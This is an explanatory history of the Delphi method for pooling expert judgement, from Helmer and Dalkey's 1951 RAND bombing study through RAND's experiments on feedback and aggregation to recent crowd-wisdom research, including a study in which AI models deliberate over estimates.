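# Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and the invention of the Delphi method at RAND

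## Why RAND wanted a better way to question experts

The Delphi method is a procedure for drawing a joint judgement from a group of experts without bringing them together. Each expert answers a questionnaire separately. The experimenters select and summarise some of the information in the answers and send it back with a new questionnaire, and the experts may then change their minds. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey, two logicians at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, first used the method in 1951, in a classified study of bombing for the US Air Force. Thousands of Delphi studies have followed, according to *The Delphi Method*, a history and manual by Gordon, a forecaster who worked with Helmer in the 1960s. Gordon searched a database of academic articles in 2008 and found that health research was by far the largest user.

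The experts who answer the questionnaires form the panel, and a round is the sending, answering and analysis of one questionnaire. Suppose a panel of seven must say how many years a new kind of engine will take to build, and the answers, in order of size, are 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 40. The median is the middle answer, 8. The average is a little over 12, because the answer of 40 pulls it up. If that answer were 400, the average would rise to nearly 64, but the median would still be 8.

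The interquartile range, here 5 to 15, holds the middle half of the answers. It later became part of the method. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which the experimenters invite panellists whose answers fall outside the range to defend or reconsider them. (RAND's catalogue lists Helmer under his full German surname.)

If the same seven people answer a second time and give 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 14, the median is still 8, but the interquartile range shrinks from 5–15 to 7–10. This narrowing is called convergence, and Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that it was pronounced in most of RAND's experiments. Convergence means only that the answers are closer to one another. If the engine actually takes twenty-five years, the median is off by seventeen years in both rounds.

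### A war nobody had fought

RAND, short for research and development, began as a contract project for the Army Air Forces. In March 1946, Project RAND was operating as a separate division of the Douglas Aircraft Company (Hounshell, 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Within two years it had more than two hundred professional staff, working on subjects such as launching an artificial satellite, atomic propulsion for aircraft and the damage that nuclear bombs would do. Douglas's managers worried that an apparent conflict of interest would hurt their chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, and the researchers felt out of place in a firm that made products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, though the Air Force still provided most of its money.

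John Williams, the head of RAND's Mathematics Division, argued in 1947 that scientific method had succeeded during the war with small, isolated parts of warfare, and that this justified RAND in trying it on the whole subject. RAND's main method was systems analysis, which used calculation to compare entire combinations of weapons and ways of using them in search of the best one. Hounshell describes how RAND's analysts kept running into what they called the specification problem. They had to work out exactly what they were maximising, what they ought to maximise, and how they could trust any optimum for a system as large and uncertain as a global nuclear war. The first big systems analysis, led by Edwin Paxson, covered more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. Someone still had to supply the quantities for such a calculation, and for a nuclear war there were no records from which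 to take many of them.

Dayé (2020), in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance among American strategists. They lacked facts, such as how much Soviet physicists understood and whether the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb at all. They also lacked a theory, because the military thought they had inherited came from wars without atomic weapons. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, reportedly read the news of Hiroshima and told his wife, "Everything that I have written is obsolete."

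Civilian experts filled this gap. Dayé is wary of the trust they received, and suggests that frightened societies tend to trust chosen figures more than those figures have earned. Scientists argued that they should have a part in military decisions because scientific procedure was the most reasonable guide available and earlier experience was a poor one. But if experience counts for little, it is hard to see what makes a physicist's guess about nuclear war better than a general's. Expert forecasts had also already failed to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. It tested its first in 1949, years earlier than anyone in the US military had predicted. Paxson's team finished its analysis in the days after the Americans learned of the test.

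RAND's analysts had to rely on judgement, with little reason to assume it was good. Some of the mathematicians had begun to treat its quality as something they could test by experiment.

### Two logicians in the Mathematics Division

Olaf Helmer was an unlikely champion of informed guesswork, because he was trained in mathematics and logic. He was born in Berlin in 1910 and studied both subjects there, taking a doctorate in 1934 with a dissertation on the axioms of geometry. He began it under the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, a leading figure in logical empiricism, which took natural science as the model for all rigorous knowledge. Reichenbach left Germany after the Nazis came to power, and the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler saw the degree through, according to Rescher (2006) in *The Berlin School of Logical Empiricism and Its Legacy*. Helmer emigrated to Britain in 1934 and wrote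 a second dissertation in London, on Russell's paradox, with Bertrand Russell among the examiners. In 1937 he moved to the United States, where he worked as research assistant to the logician Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and then taught mathematics.

Helmer's last work before RAND was highly formal philosophy. In 1944 and 1945 he collaborated with Paul Oppenheim, a wealthy amateur philosopher in Princeton, on a measure of how strongly evidence confirms a scientific theory. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who later worked with both men, describes the work in a collection of his papers, *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy* (Rescher 2005). Oppenheim's group had defined a degree of confirmation, but Carnap pointed out that using their formula amounted to learning nothing from past experience. Helmer then proposed that a good theory is one that leads people to expect what they go on to observe. Instead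 of asking how probable a theory is given the evidence, one compares the rival theories T1, T2, … Tn and looks for the one that makes pr(evidence/theory), the probability of the evidence given the theory, largest.

Helmer joined RAND in 1946, following Williams, under whom he had done mathematical war work. His identity card was number 5. Rescher writes that at RAND Helmer came to believe that formalisms could not yield useful predictions and that prediction needed a systematic use of human judgement. Rescher attributes this to Helmer's contact with military theorists and economists, who had to forecast where formulas were little help. Helmer may have helped bring such people to RAND. In the recollections of former staff collected in Digby's *Early RAND* (2001), Robert Specht of the Mathematics Division thought that Helmer had the idea of adding economics and social science divisions and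 that Williams made it happen.

Norman Dalkey came from the same small circle. He was born in California in 1915, studied under Carnap as a graduate student in Chicago in 1939–40, and took his doctorate under Reichenbach in Los Angeles in 1942. Rescher also lists Helmer among Dalkey's supervisors in Chicago, although by Rescher's own dates Helmer was then teaching mathematics at Urbana. Dalkey joined the Mathematics Division in 1948, worked in Helmer's group on prediction, and stayed at RAND until he retired in 1983. A colleague in Digby's collection remembered him as a "philosopher-mathematician" who claimed to be one of three people in the world who really understood *Principia Mathematica*, the vast treatise on logic by Russell and Alfred North Whitehead.

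It is hard to say how much of Delphi is owed to Helmer and how much to Dalkey. Neither Rescher nor Gordon divides the design of the first experiment between them. Rescher compares the method to the proverbial camel, an animal designed by a committee, but insists that Helmer headed the committee. He also describes Helmer as impatient with detail and inclined to leave the writing to collaborators. That fits the order of names on the report of the first experiment, which lists Dalkey before Helmer, but it would be rash to infer more from the order.

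Rescher took no part in the 1951 experiment, though many accounts, including Gordon's, name him as a third inventor. By his own recollection in Digby's collection, he started work at RAND in May 1954. In his 2006 essay he credits the method to his collaboration with Helmer and Dalkey in 1954–56, but in the 2005 book he places its first use before his arrival, and the dates support the book. He contributed a theoretical defence of using expert judgement in fields without exact laws, which he and Helmer wrote as a RAND paper in 1958.

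### Testing the forecasters

The earliest step towards Delphi at RAND was a proposal in *An Experiment in Estimation* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1947) for an experiment to appraise the "predicting reliability of available personnel". Helmer-Hirschberg also suggested two further experiments, on the effects of group size and additional information. Anyone who consults experts has to decide whom to ask, how many to ask, and what to tell them first. Delphi later went further by including the panel's own earlier answers in the additional information.

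Abraham Kaplan, A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick then ran a study of actual predictions. Kaplan was a philosopher and RAND consultant, another of Reichenbach's doctoral students and a friend of Dalkey's from Chicago; Girshick was a statistician. Both were already around Project RAND in December 1947, when a visitor met them and Helmer, according to Digby's collection. The three did the study in about 1948, circulated it as a RAND paper, "The Prediction of Social and Technological Events", in April 1949, and published it in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1950. They compared the success of different groups of forecasters. They also broke down the results by the basis of the predictions, so they could ask whether some grounds for a forecast served better than others. Rescher calls the study a precursor that helped set the stage for Delphi. Dayé begins his history of RAND's work on expert prediction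 with the same run of experiments, from 1947 to 1951, under the heading "The Wisdom of the Group".

Experimenters can score predictions about social and technological events once the events have happened or failed to happen. The Air Force's most pressing questions could not be scored this way. Nobody could check an estimate of what a nuclear campaign would take without fighting one. Experiments like Kaplan's could therefore support the use of expert groups only by analogy, by assuming that what helps people predict events also helps them make estimates that can't be checked.

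Forecasts of horse races can be checked even sooner, and a well-known story about Delphi's origin concerns them. Gordon recalls a "little known" in-house project at RAND to find a way of combining racing handicappers' forecasts that would beat any single handicapper. Handicappers, who assess horses' chances for bettors, were experts of a sort, newspapers printed their opinions every day, and the results were in within twenty-four hours. Gordon writes that work on Delphi came next.

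The story is plausible, but it rests on Gordon's recollection. He cites no document for it, and he places both the racing project and the beginning of Delphi in the early 1960s, although Delphi began about ten years earlier. RAND did have at least one racing enthusiast, Jess Marcum. Sam Cohen, a RAND physicist, recalls in Digby's collection that he took Marcum, his colleague, to the Hollywood Park track one afternoon in the spring of 1951. Marcum went on to work out a betting system from years of the *Daily Racing Form* and won so much in Las Vegas that the bookmakers barred him. But he did this privately, using statistics rather than pooled expert opinion, so it doesn't confirm Gordon's account.

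### The name and the date

The name came from the sanctuary at Delphi in Greece, where an oracle answered questions about the future. Gordon says the RAND group meant it humorously. RAND used the name from the start. The title of the report on the 1951 study includes "Project Delphi", RAND's name for its experiments on the use of experts. The method's inventors came to dislike the association with oracles, which hinted at the occult. Their dislike is understandable, since a visitor to the oracle accepted the answer on authority, whereas Helmer had begun by asking how far anyone's predictions deserved to be relied on.

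Writers have dated the method anywhere from the late 1940s to the early 1960s, and most of their dates match a real event. Sackman, who assessed Delphi for RAND in the 1970s, put its origin in the late 1940s. Helmer's proposal and the Kaplan study date from those years, and in 1948 RAND became independent and Dalkey arrived. Dalkey could hardly have run a Delphi experiment on secret bombing plans so soon after arriving, because an engineer who started at RAND in February 1949 remembered finding him among the staff still waiting for security clearance.

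The first experiment took place in 1951, and Dalkey and Helmer's memorandum on it dates from November of that year. Rescher gives November 1952 in the 2005 book, which looks like a slip. The year 1953 also appears in print, but neither Rescher's chronology nor Dayé's lists a step in the method's development for that year. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* gives the date as the "late 1950s". Helmer, who helped found the institute in 1968, and Rescher wrote a theoretical paper in 1958 that fits this date, and they published it in a journal the following year.

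The early 1960s, the date Gordon gives, are when outsiders could first read about the method. RAND released an abridged version of the bombing memorandum in 1962, and Dalkey and Helmer published their paper on it in 1963. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer published a long-range forecast with 82 panellists, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon calls this the first published Delphi study, but the bombing paper came out a year earlier. His mistake is understandable, since the original experiment had been classified for more than ten years.

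## The 1951 bombing study, round by round

Helmer and Dalkey asked seven people to act as a Soviet planner choosing targets in American industry. Each had to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. Popular accounts tend to overstate the question. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, the panel had to say how many bombs could "destroy the USA".

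Asking how many bombs it would take to destroy a country is much vaguer, because two people who disagree about what counts as destroying it will give different numbers even if they agree about everything that bombs do. If the question specifies the cut in output, different answers are more likely to reflect disagreement about the facts. The study's question also set the size of every bomb at 20 kilotons, about as powerful as those dropped on Japan in 1945.

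The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability (how well buildings and machinery stand up to attack), a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Having so many economists made sense because the loss of munitions depends not only on the damage to factories but also on whether other factories can make the same parts, how long existing stocks will last and how soon repairs can be finished. The panel looks weaker on the damage itself, since judging by their professions, only one of the seven specialized in it.

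### From 50 bombs to 5,000

First-round estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. heise online reports that the panellists gave their estimates anonymously and that further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range.

The panellists who answered 50 and 5,000 might have seen the problem in similar ways, because fairly modest differences can produce a hundredfold gap. Suppose that each panellist reaches a total by multiplying three quantities, such as the number of factories to hit, the bombs needed for each, and an allowance for factories that reopen. If the highest and lowest figures for each quantity differ by a factor of a little under five, the totals can differ by a factor of 100.

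In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe their method as a series of "questionnaires in depth interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". The feedback is "controlled" because the experimenters choose what goes back to the panel. They broke the main question into component judgements as well as asking for a total, so they could see where two panellists diverged and direct the next questionnaire there. A panellist who had overlooked repairs, for example, could then reconsider that point without adopting somebody else's total.

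heise online passes over the intermediate estimates and goes straight to the final range. It puts the top of that range at 367 bombs in one paragraph and at 360 in another. The headline also has 360, but the choice makes little difference to the result:

| Estimates | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First round | 50 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Final, if the highest was 360 | 167 | 360 | 2.16 |
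| Final, if the highest was 367 | 167 | 367 | 2.20 |

The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell by a factor of about 46, mostly because the highest estimate fell by a factor of about 14, while the lowest rose by a factor of a little over 3. The panellist who began at 5,000 therefore ended with less than a tenth of that figure.

The ratio makes the change look as dramatic as possible because it depends only on the highest and lowest of the seven answers. If the second-highest answer in the first round had been 500, leaving out the highest would have reduced the opening ratio from 100 to 10. The interquartile range would better show how far the group as a whole had moved.

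Helmer and Dalkey may also have caused some of the narrowing themselves, since they corrected the panel's estimates before arriving at the final figures. Replacing inconsistent assumptions with a common one can bring seven totals closer together without anyone changing their mind. The panelists did move closer together on their own to some extent. Sustainability Methods, a wiki about research methods, reproduces results from the 1963 paper and describes individual estimates as converging over the course of the procedure. But heise online does not separate the panel's last answers from the corrected ones, and it would be wrong to credit the whole fall from 100 to about 2 to the feedback.

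### An answer nobody could check

The panel's final range could still have been far from the truth, and even a real war would have tested it poorly. The attacker might have used a different number of bombs on different targets, and nobody could have observed how many munitions the same factories would have made without the damage.

Dalkey accepted this limit. In *Delphi*, a talk to a symposium on long-range forecasting, Dalkey (1967) separates exercises whose answers the experimenters can look up from those whose answers they can't. For the second kind, he says, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". He cites the bombing paper as one of his two examples.

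Dalkey points out that even when nobody knows the true answer, the median is always at least as good as the estimates of half the respondents. If seven answers are ranked by size and the truth lies above the fourth, the three lowest answers must be at least as far from the truth as the fourth is. If the truth lies below the fourth, the same holds for the three highest. But this is true of the first round as well as the last, so it gives no reason to think that the later rounds improved the estimate. It also doesn't limit how wrong the median can be.

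It is unclear whether the number itself influenced anyone. heise online reports that the Navy rejected the study, the Air Force welcomed it, and the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter based his influential 1958 report "The Delicate Balance of Terror" on its findings. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Dalkey's statement in 1967 that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision. He described the policy-related studies he knew of as more like exploratory exercises, which tested whether the procedure was manageable with large subjects and scattered experts. Wohlstetter could have drawn on the study informally, but Dalkey was in a good position to know of any official use, so his account seems safer.

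### The model behind the estimates

Sixteen years after the bombing exercise, Dalkey singled out a by-product of it, "the skeleton of a model", which was "later fleshed out in great detail". A model here means an explicit account of which quantities matter to a problem and how they combine to give an answer.

Dalkey brought up the bombing study in reply to a common idea about Delphi, that experts should supply the missing numbers for a model analysts already have. He found the idea appealing at times but thought it was incomplete, because a field that lacks data usually lacks a formal model too. A panellist who says 300 bombs still has some rough scheme in mind, perhaps one never written down, and Dalkey considered Delphi one of the most efficient ways he knew of "uncovering" such schemes.

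This is the judgement of one of the method's inventors, and the talk does not describe the model. Still, there is good reason to value a model above the final range. The estimates were for 20-kiloton bombs, and within a few years both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested far more powerful ones. A count of the old bombs could not easily be adapted to the new ones, but with a model, analysts could change the damage figure for each bomb and recalculate the total. They could also look for evidence on the separate parts of the model, even though nobody could test the whole.

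## What each design rule does, and how it was tested

In the bombing study, the panel's estimates moved closer together, but nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate. RAND's later experiments used questions with known answers, so the experimenters could measure accuracy as well as agreement and begin to separate the effects of each part of the method.

Delphi's design rules were meant to address what Dalkey argued in 1967 were the three main faults of committees. First, one member may dominate. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that influence over a group had no significant correlation with competence. Second, much of the talk is "noise", irrelevant or repetitive material that obscures what matters. Third, members feel pressure to agree, which favours compromise.

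According to Dalkey, anonymity counters the influence of dominant members, controlled feedback reduces noise, and a statistical summary of the answers reduces pressure to agree. He treated iteration, which means repeating a question over several rounds, as part of controlled feedback. But people can reconsider an answer without learning what anyone else thinks, and RAND tested that separately. *Group Judgment Technology*, the plan for a later project that Dalkey led, describes the early rules as intuitive "fixes" for problems that people had noticed informally, so it was still unclear whether they worked.

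### Anonymity

Because panellists answer separately and the experimenters pass on the answers without names, nobody can defer to the most senior panellist or wear the others down by talking. Panellists can also change their answers without publicly reversing themselves. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) makes this point by quoting Helmer and Rescher on people's unwillingness to abandon opinions they have expressed in public.

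Anonymity hides panelists' knowledge as well as their status. A member of the bombing panel who saw an unsigned damage estimate could not have known whether it came from the one specialist in physical damage.

In the summer of 1967, Dalkey's team compared questionnaires with discussion, using ten graduate students working as RAND consultants. The students answered twenty almanac questions, which ask for quantities that the panel doesn't know but the experimenters can look up. Each of two five-person groups answered ten by discussion and ten by questionnaire. Dalkey expected discussion to do better, because people can exchange far more information in conversation, and the team designed the discussions to work well. A randomly chosen leader listed all the relevant information on a blackboard. The group then devised as many ways to estimate the answer as it could, made an estimate with each,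 and tried to agree on one figure.

The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. However, a comparison that ranked the answers by accuracy showed a statistically significant advantage for questionnaires. Dalkey concluded that if the discussion groups had begun by writing down anonymous guesses, the median of those guesses would have been more accurate than the answer they reached by discussion.

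Further comparisons gave more mixed results. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) describes an experiment in which 23 people answered twenty questions, received feedback and answered again. The median improved on 8 questions and got worse on 4. The participants then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave new individual answers. This time the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8.

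Robert Campbell, a doctoral student at UCLA, got a much more lopsided result in 1966. Students in two business forecasting seminars predicted 16 economic series. Those using Delphi were more accurate on 13, and those free to consult one another however they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups meet to discuss a few of the series. Discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse for the Delphi groups. It improved six of nine for the others, so talking seemed to help people who hadn't already gone through the questionnaires.

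None of these comparisons isolates the effect of anonymity. People in a discussion know who holds which view, but they also exchange different information, and in most of these tests they had to agree on a single answer.

### Iteration

A second attempt gives people a chance to catch a slip or remember something relevant. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) describes an exercise to find out how much of Delphi's effect came from this alone. RAND staff answered twenty almanac questions. A group of 23 received feedback over four questionnaires, while a control group of 11 answered only twice, with no feedback and no reminder of their first answers.

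Brown explains that they measured accuracy by taking the absolute value of log(x/T) for each question, where x is the group's median and T is the true answer, and adding up the results. On this scale, an estimate of twice the truth is as wrong as one of half the truth. By the second round, the group of 11 was as accurate as the group of 23, and its answers had converged about as much on all but two questions.

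Dalkey took this as a sign that "rethinking" was a major factor. The feedback had some effect on the spread of answers. The second interquartile range lay inside the first on all twenty questions for the group of 23, but on only thirteen for the control group of 11. The comparison doesn't show that rethinking makes people more accurate, because it compares the two groups after the second round, and the control group may have been better guessers to begin with.

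Dalkey's larger series of experiments in 1968 included a more direct test, which compared each group's first and second answers. Two groups of students answered twenty questions, then answered them again without feedback, one group after a day and the other after half an hour. A third group received feedback.

| Second round compared with first | Median better | Same | Worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
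| Feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| No feedback, one day later | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| No feedback, half an hour later | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Rethinking alone produced no net gain here, but the evidence for feedback is also weak, since feedback produced a net gain of only three questions. When the experimenters gave ordinary feedback to the other two groups before a third round, one group improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5, while the other improved on 6 and got worse on 6. Dalkey wrote that these groups showed "definite improvement" with feedback, which seems true of only one of them.

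There is even less reason to think that accuracy keeps improving with more rounds. In the 1967 comparison with discussion, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on the second round than on the fourth. Dalkey couldn't tell whether the students were tired or had used up their relevant information and were just wandering. Extra rounds are still common. Of the 287 studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 54 per cent held three rounds, 36 per cent held two, and about half gave no clear criterion for stopping.

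### Controlled feedback

In 1951 the experimenters relied on interviews and on questions about parts of the problem. In the later standard form, experimenters return the median and interquartile range, ask people with outlying answers for their reasons, circulate those reasons for criticism, and then circulate the counter-arguments before a final estimate.

Brown illustrates this with a question about the world's population in 2000, simplified from Gordon and Helmer's forecasting study. After the first estimates, panellists received the median and interquartile range and gave reasons for their answers. Those with low estimates mentioned birth control and rising prosperity, and those with high estimates mentioned medical advances and better agriculture. In the third round they criticised one another's reasons and gave more detailed figures. They expected the birth rate, then 36 per thousand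 people, to fall to between 15 and 26, and the death rate to fall from 19 to between 10 and 17. In the fourth round they saw a summary of the arguments and gave their final estimates.

Combining the highest birth rate with the lowest death rate gives annual growth of 16 per thousand, just below the existing rate of 17. The opposite combination gives a slow decline. When the rates are given separately, two people with very different totals can see whether they disagree about births, deaths or both.

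But feedback can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. Here is an invented example, in which seven panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 250:

| Round | Answers | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40, 80, 100, 120, 150, 400, 3,000 | 120 | 90–275 |
| 2 | 80, 100, 110, 120, 140, 200, 400 | 120 | 105–170 |

(The quartiles here fall halfway between neighbouring answers. Taking the second and sixth answers instead, as in the earlier example of the engine, gives 80–400 and 100–200, with the same outcome.)

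The interquartile range includes the true value in the first round but not in the second. Every panellist except the one who said 120 has moved towards the median, but nobody has crossed it, so the median hasn't changed. A reader who saw only the second round would probably think the panel knew more than it did.

Dalkey found that feedback can improve the median partly because "holdouts", who kept their first answers, tended to be more accurate than "swingers", who changed them. He used averages to study this because they show small shifts more clearly. The whole group's average must lie between the holdouts' average and the swingers' average, so when the swingers move towards the group's average, it shifts towards the holdouts' and therefore usually towards the truth. This accounted for only some of the improvement. Among people whose first answers were equally far from the median, those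 further from the truth moved more, which suggests that they had relevant knowledge they hadn't yet used. However, distance from the median had a much stronger effect on how far people moved than distance from the truth.

The mechanism depends on the holdouts being right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-type experiment using questions that each suggest one compelling but wrong answer. Many participants gave that answer confidently, and social influence made this worse.

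Dalkey's 1968 series tested feedback on a much larger scale than the earlier exercises. The participants, mostly UCLA students in groups of 11 to 30, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. For 220 questions with feedback, the median improved on 89, stayed the same on 80 and got worse on 51. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains, and Dalkey calculated that chance was unlikely to explain this. This is the best early evidence for Delphi, but the results show only how often the median improved, not by how much.

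The improvement was disappointingly small. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) gives average errors on a logarithmic scale like the one from 1964. In the control groups, which received ordinary feedback, the error fell by only about 4 or 5 per cent between rounds. For one set of groups it fell from 1.00 to 0.96, which means that a typical median was wrong by a factor of 2.7 before the feedback and 2.6 after it.

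Dalkey and Brown wanted to know whether the results for almanac questions would hold when the answers didn't exist yet, so they asked 151 students, working in groups, to predict economic, demographic and political figures up to about six months ahead. They later obtained usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions. The medians improved in 35 per cent of cases and got worse in 11 per cent, compared with 36 and 25 per cent for almanac questions. This is reassuring for forecasters, although the participants were students and the forecasts were short-range.

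The group's answers converged far more than they improved in accuracy. Dalkey and Brown divided the group's error by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to see whether the two shrank together. The ratio fell on only three of the 32 questions and rose on the rest by a median factor of 1.8. They called this "overconvergence". In the invented example, the ratio rises from about 0.5 to 1.4 because the error stays the same while the spread shrinks. The final range in a Delphi study therefore isn't a reliable measure of how uncertain the answer is.

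RAND tried several ways of improving the feedback. Dalkey suspected that the median gave people too obvious a target, and proposed telling them only where their own answers ranked in the group. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) found no improvement from this. Circulating people's reasons for their answers didn't help either in the 1968 experiments. That result may not carry over to real panels, since a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has less to explain than an engineer estimating how long a factory will take to repair.

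Giving groups a relevant fact reduced error much more than ordinary feedback did. In one series with almanac questions, the experimenters gave some groups such a fact before the second round, and those groups' average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81. Their typical medians went from being wrong by a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2. The control groups received ordinary feedback, and their error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. If an easy search can turn up a relevant fact, sending it to the panel would probably help more than adding another round of opinion.

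### Statistical aggregation

The experimenters take the median of the final answers as the group's answer, so nobody has to agree to it and a dissenter's estimate still counts. Dalkey notes that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, and generally beats more than half if the truth lies within the range of answers. In the first round of the invented example, only the panellist who said 150 is closer to the truth than the median.

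The average is instead guaranteed to have an error no larger than the individuals' average error, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. But one extreme answer can make that guarantee almost useless. The first-round average is about 556, which is further from 250 than six of the seven answers.

Pooling also works better with more people. Dalkey drew groups of different sizes at random from the experimental answers and found that the average error kept falling up to 29 people, the largest size available. Pairs of randomly drawn groups agreed more closely as the groups got bigger.

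Neither the median nor a larger panel can remove a mistake that most people share. RAND's participants tended to underestimate uncertain quantities, and *Group Judgment Technology* includes a simple correction for this, which uses the 63rd percentile of their estimates instead of the median. In earlier experiments this reduced the logarithmic error by about 30 per cent on average, several times the gain from ordinary feedback. But Dalkey's project was still looking for a theoretical reason to use that number, and a correction chosen to fit almanac questions could easily fail on other kinds of questions.

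The median can also discard the best answer, because an outlier may be the only person who knows something important. Asking for reasons gives that person a chance to persuade the others, which is probably the best argument for keeping that step despite its poor results with students.

### Self-rated competence

One refinement is to give more weight to people who know more. In the procedure Brown describes, panellists rate their own competence on each question from 1 to 4, with 1 as the highest rating. The 1964 exercise had already used self-ratings to compute a consensus.

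Tests of self-ratings gave inconsistent results. In 1967 Dalkey reported that self-ratings generally had no significant correlation with individual accuracy, but that a more confident subgroup usually did slightly better than the whole group. In the 1968 experiments the confident subgroups did not have this advantage. RAND later published a separate report, *The Delphi Method, III*, on using self-ratings to choose subgroups. In a later project plan, Dalkey listed choosing subgroups this way among the changes that helped much more than the switch from discussion to anonymous feedback.

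The higher a group's average rating on a question, the smaller its error tended to be. The spread of first-round answers gave further information about the likely error. Among the questions with the highest average ratings in the 1968 series, the typical error was about 15 per cent when the spread was smallest, but a factor of 2.6 when the spread was considerably larger. Dalkey and Brown found that the average rating and the spread were both better guides to accuracy for forecasts than for almanac questions.

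### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research gives a clearer account of why feedback can help individuals more than it helps the group. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses the Diversity Prediction Theorem, which can be written as:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

Variance is another measure of spread. Social influence improves the average answer only if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces variance. If the truth is 250 and two people answer 200 and 300, each is wrong by 50 but their average is exactly right. If they then talk and change their answers to 220 and 240, both are closer to the truth, but their average is wrong by 20. The mean squared error of their individual answers has fallen from 2,500 to 500, while the variance has fallen further, from 2,500 to 100.

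*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes the same tension in the experimental literature, where seeing other people's estimates can improve accuracy but can also make people's errors more alike. This fits RAND's finding of small gains and too much convergence. The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't apply exactly to the median.

RAND's case against discussion has held up less well. *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* (Stafford) describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at a TEDx event answered estimation questions, and a laboratory follow-up. Averaging the answers agreed by just four laboratory discussion groups gave more accurate estimates than averaging the answers of the entire crowd. Participants seemed to deliberate rather than follow the most confident member or mechanically drop outliers. *The Wisdom of Artificial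 Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that other researchers have replicated this advantage of small-group discussion in several settings, although the wider evidence on social influence is mixed.

They also compared discussion with numerical feedback, using AI models instead of people. Three small models from different companies estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar. In one condition, each model saw only the other two models' estimates and then revised its own, which is close to a Delphi round without reasons. This made the estimates more accurate. In another condition, the models discussed the photograph and tried to agree, which improved accuracy more. The squared error of the agreed answers, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of the models' first answers.

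It is unclear how far this result applies to human experts, but like the human experiments, it suggests that discussion can add something beyond an exchange of numbers. It does not vindicate committees. Each model spoke once per turn, in random order, and messages averaged seven words, so no model could dominate by talking more and there was little room for noise. The human experiment also averaged the answers of several separate groups, which kept some of the independence that a single large meeting would lose. Discussion did not help when all three participants were copies of the same model.

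## The 1963 paper, its claims and its critics

Dalkey and Helmer's memorandum of November 1951 was classified, so outsiders could not judge the method for more than ten years. RAND issued a public version in 1962, and *Management Science* published the account as a ten-page paper in April 1963. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023) describes the 1963 paper as the first peer-reviewed journal article on Delphi.

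RAND catalogues the public text by Dalkey and Helmer as an "unrestricted abridgement and revision" of the original report. The abridgement kept the panel's individual estimates, which later writers could reproduce from the 1963 paper. By then a calculation for 20-kiloton bombs had little military use, which probably made it easier to release.

The 1963 paper revises the earlier text as well as abridging it, so a given sentence may not date from 1951. Dalkey and Helmer had more than a decade to reconsider the experiment, and Helmer spent part of that time working out a theory of expert judgement with Rescher. The paper is therefore better evidence of how they saw Delphi in the early 1960s than of what they had in mind when they began.

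### What "reliable" meant

According to Dalkey and Helmer, the purpose of the method was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. "Reliable" could mean at least three things here. The consensus might be likely to be true. A second panel might reproduce it, which is closer to what psychologists mean by a reliable test. Or the answers might just lie close together. Dalkey used the word in this last sense in 1967, when he explained that by reliability he meant the range of the estimates.

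Measurements can easily be consistent and still be wrong. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high gives the same reading every time, and ten such thermometers would agree with one another. The bombing study narrowed the range of its experts' estimates, but it used a single panel of seven, so it could not show that another seven experts would have reached a similar range.

"Most reliable" also implies a comparison. Dalkey described what officials usually did when their advisers disagreed. Some picked one adviser, for reasons ranging from personal friendship to "lustre" within the profession, and others appointed a committee. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), Helmer made much the same case against committees as Dalkey, and also warned that members may join a majority because it is a majority.

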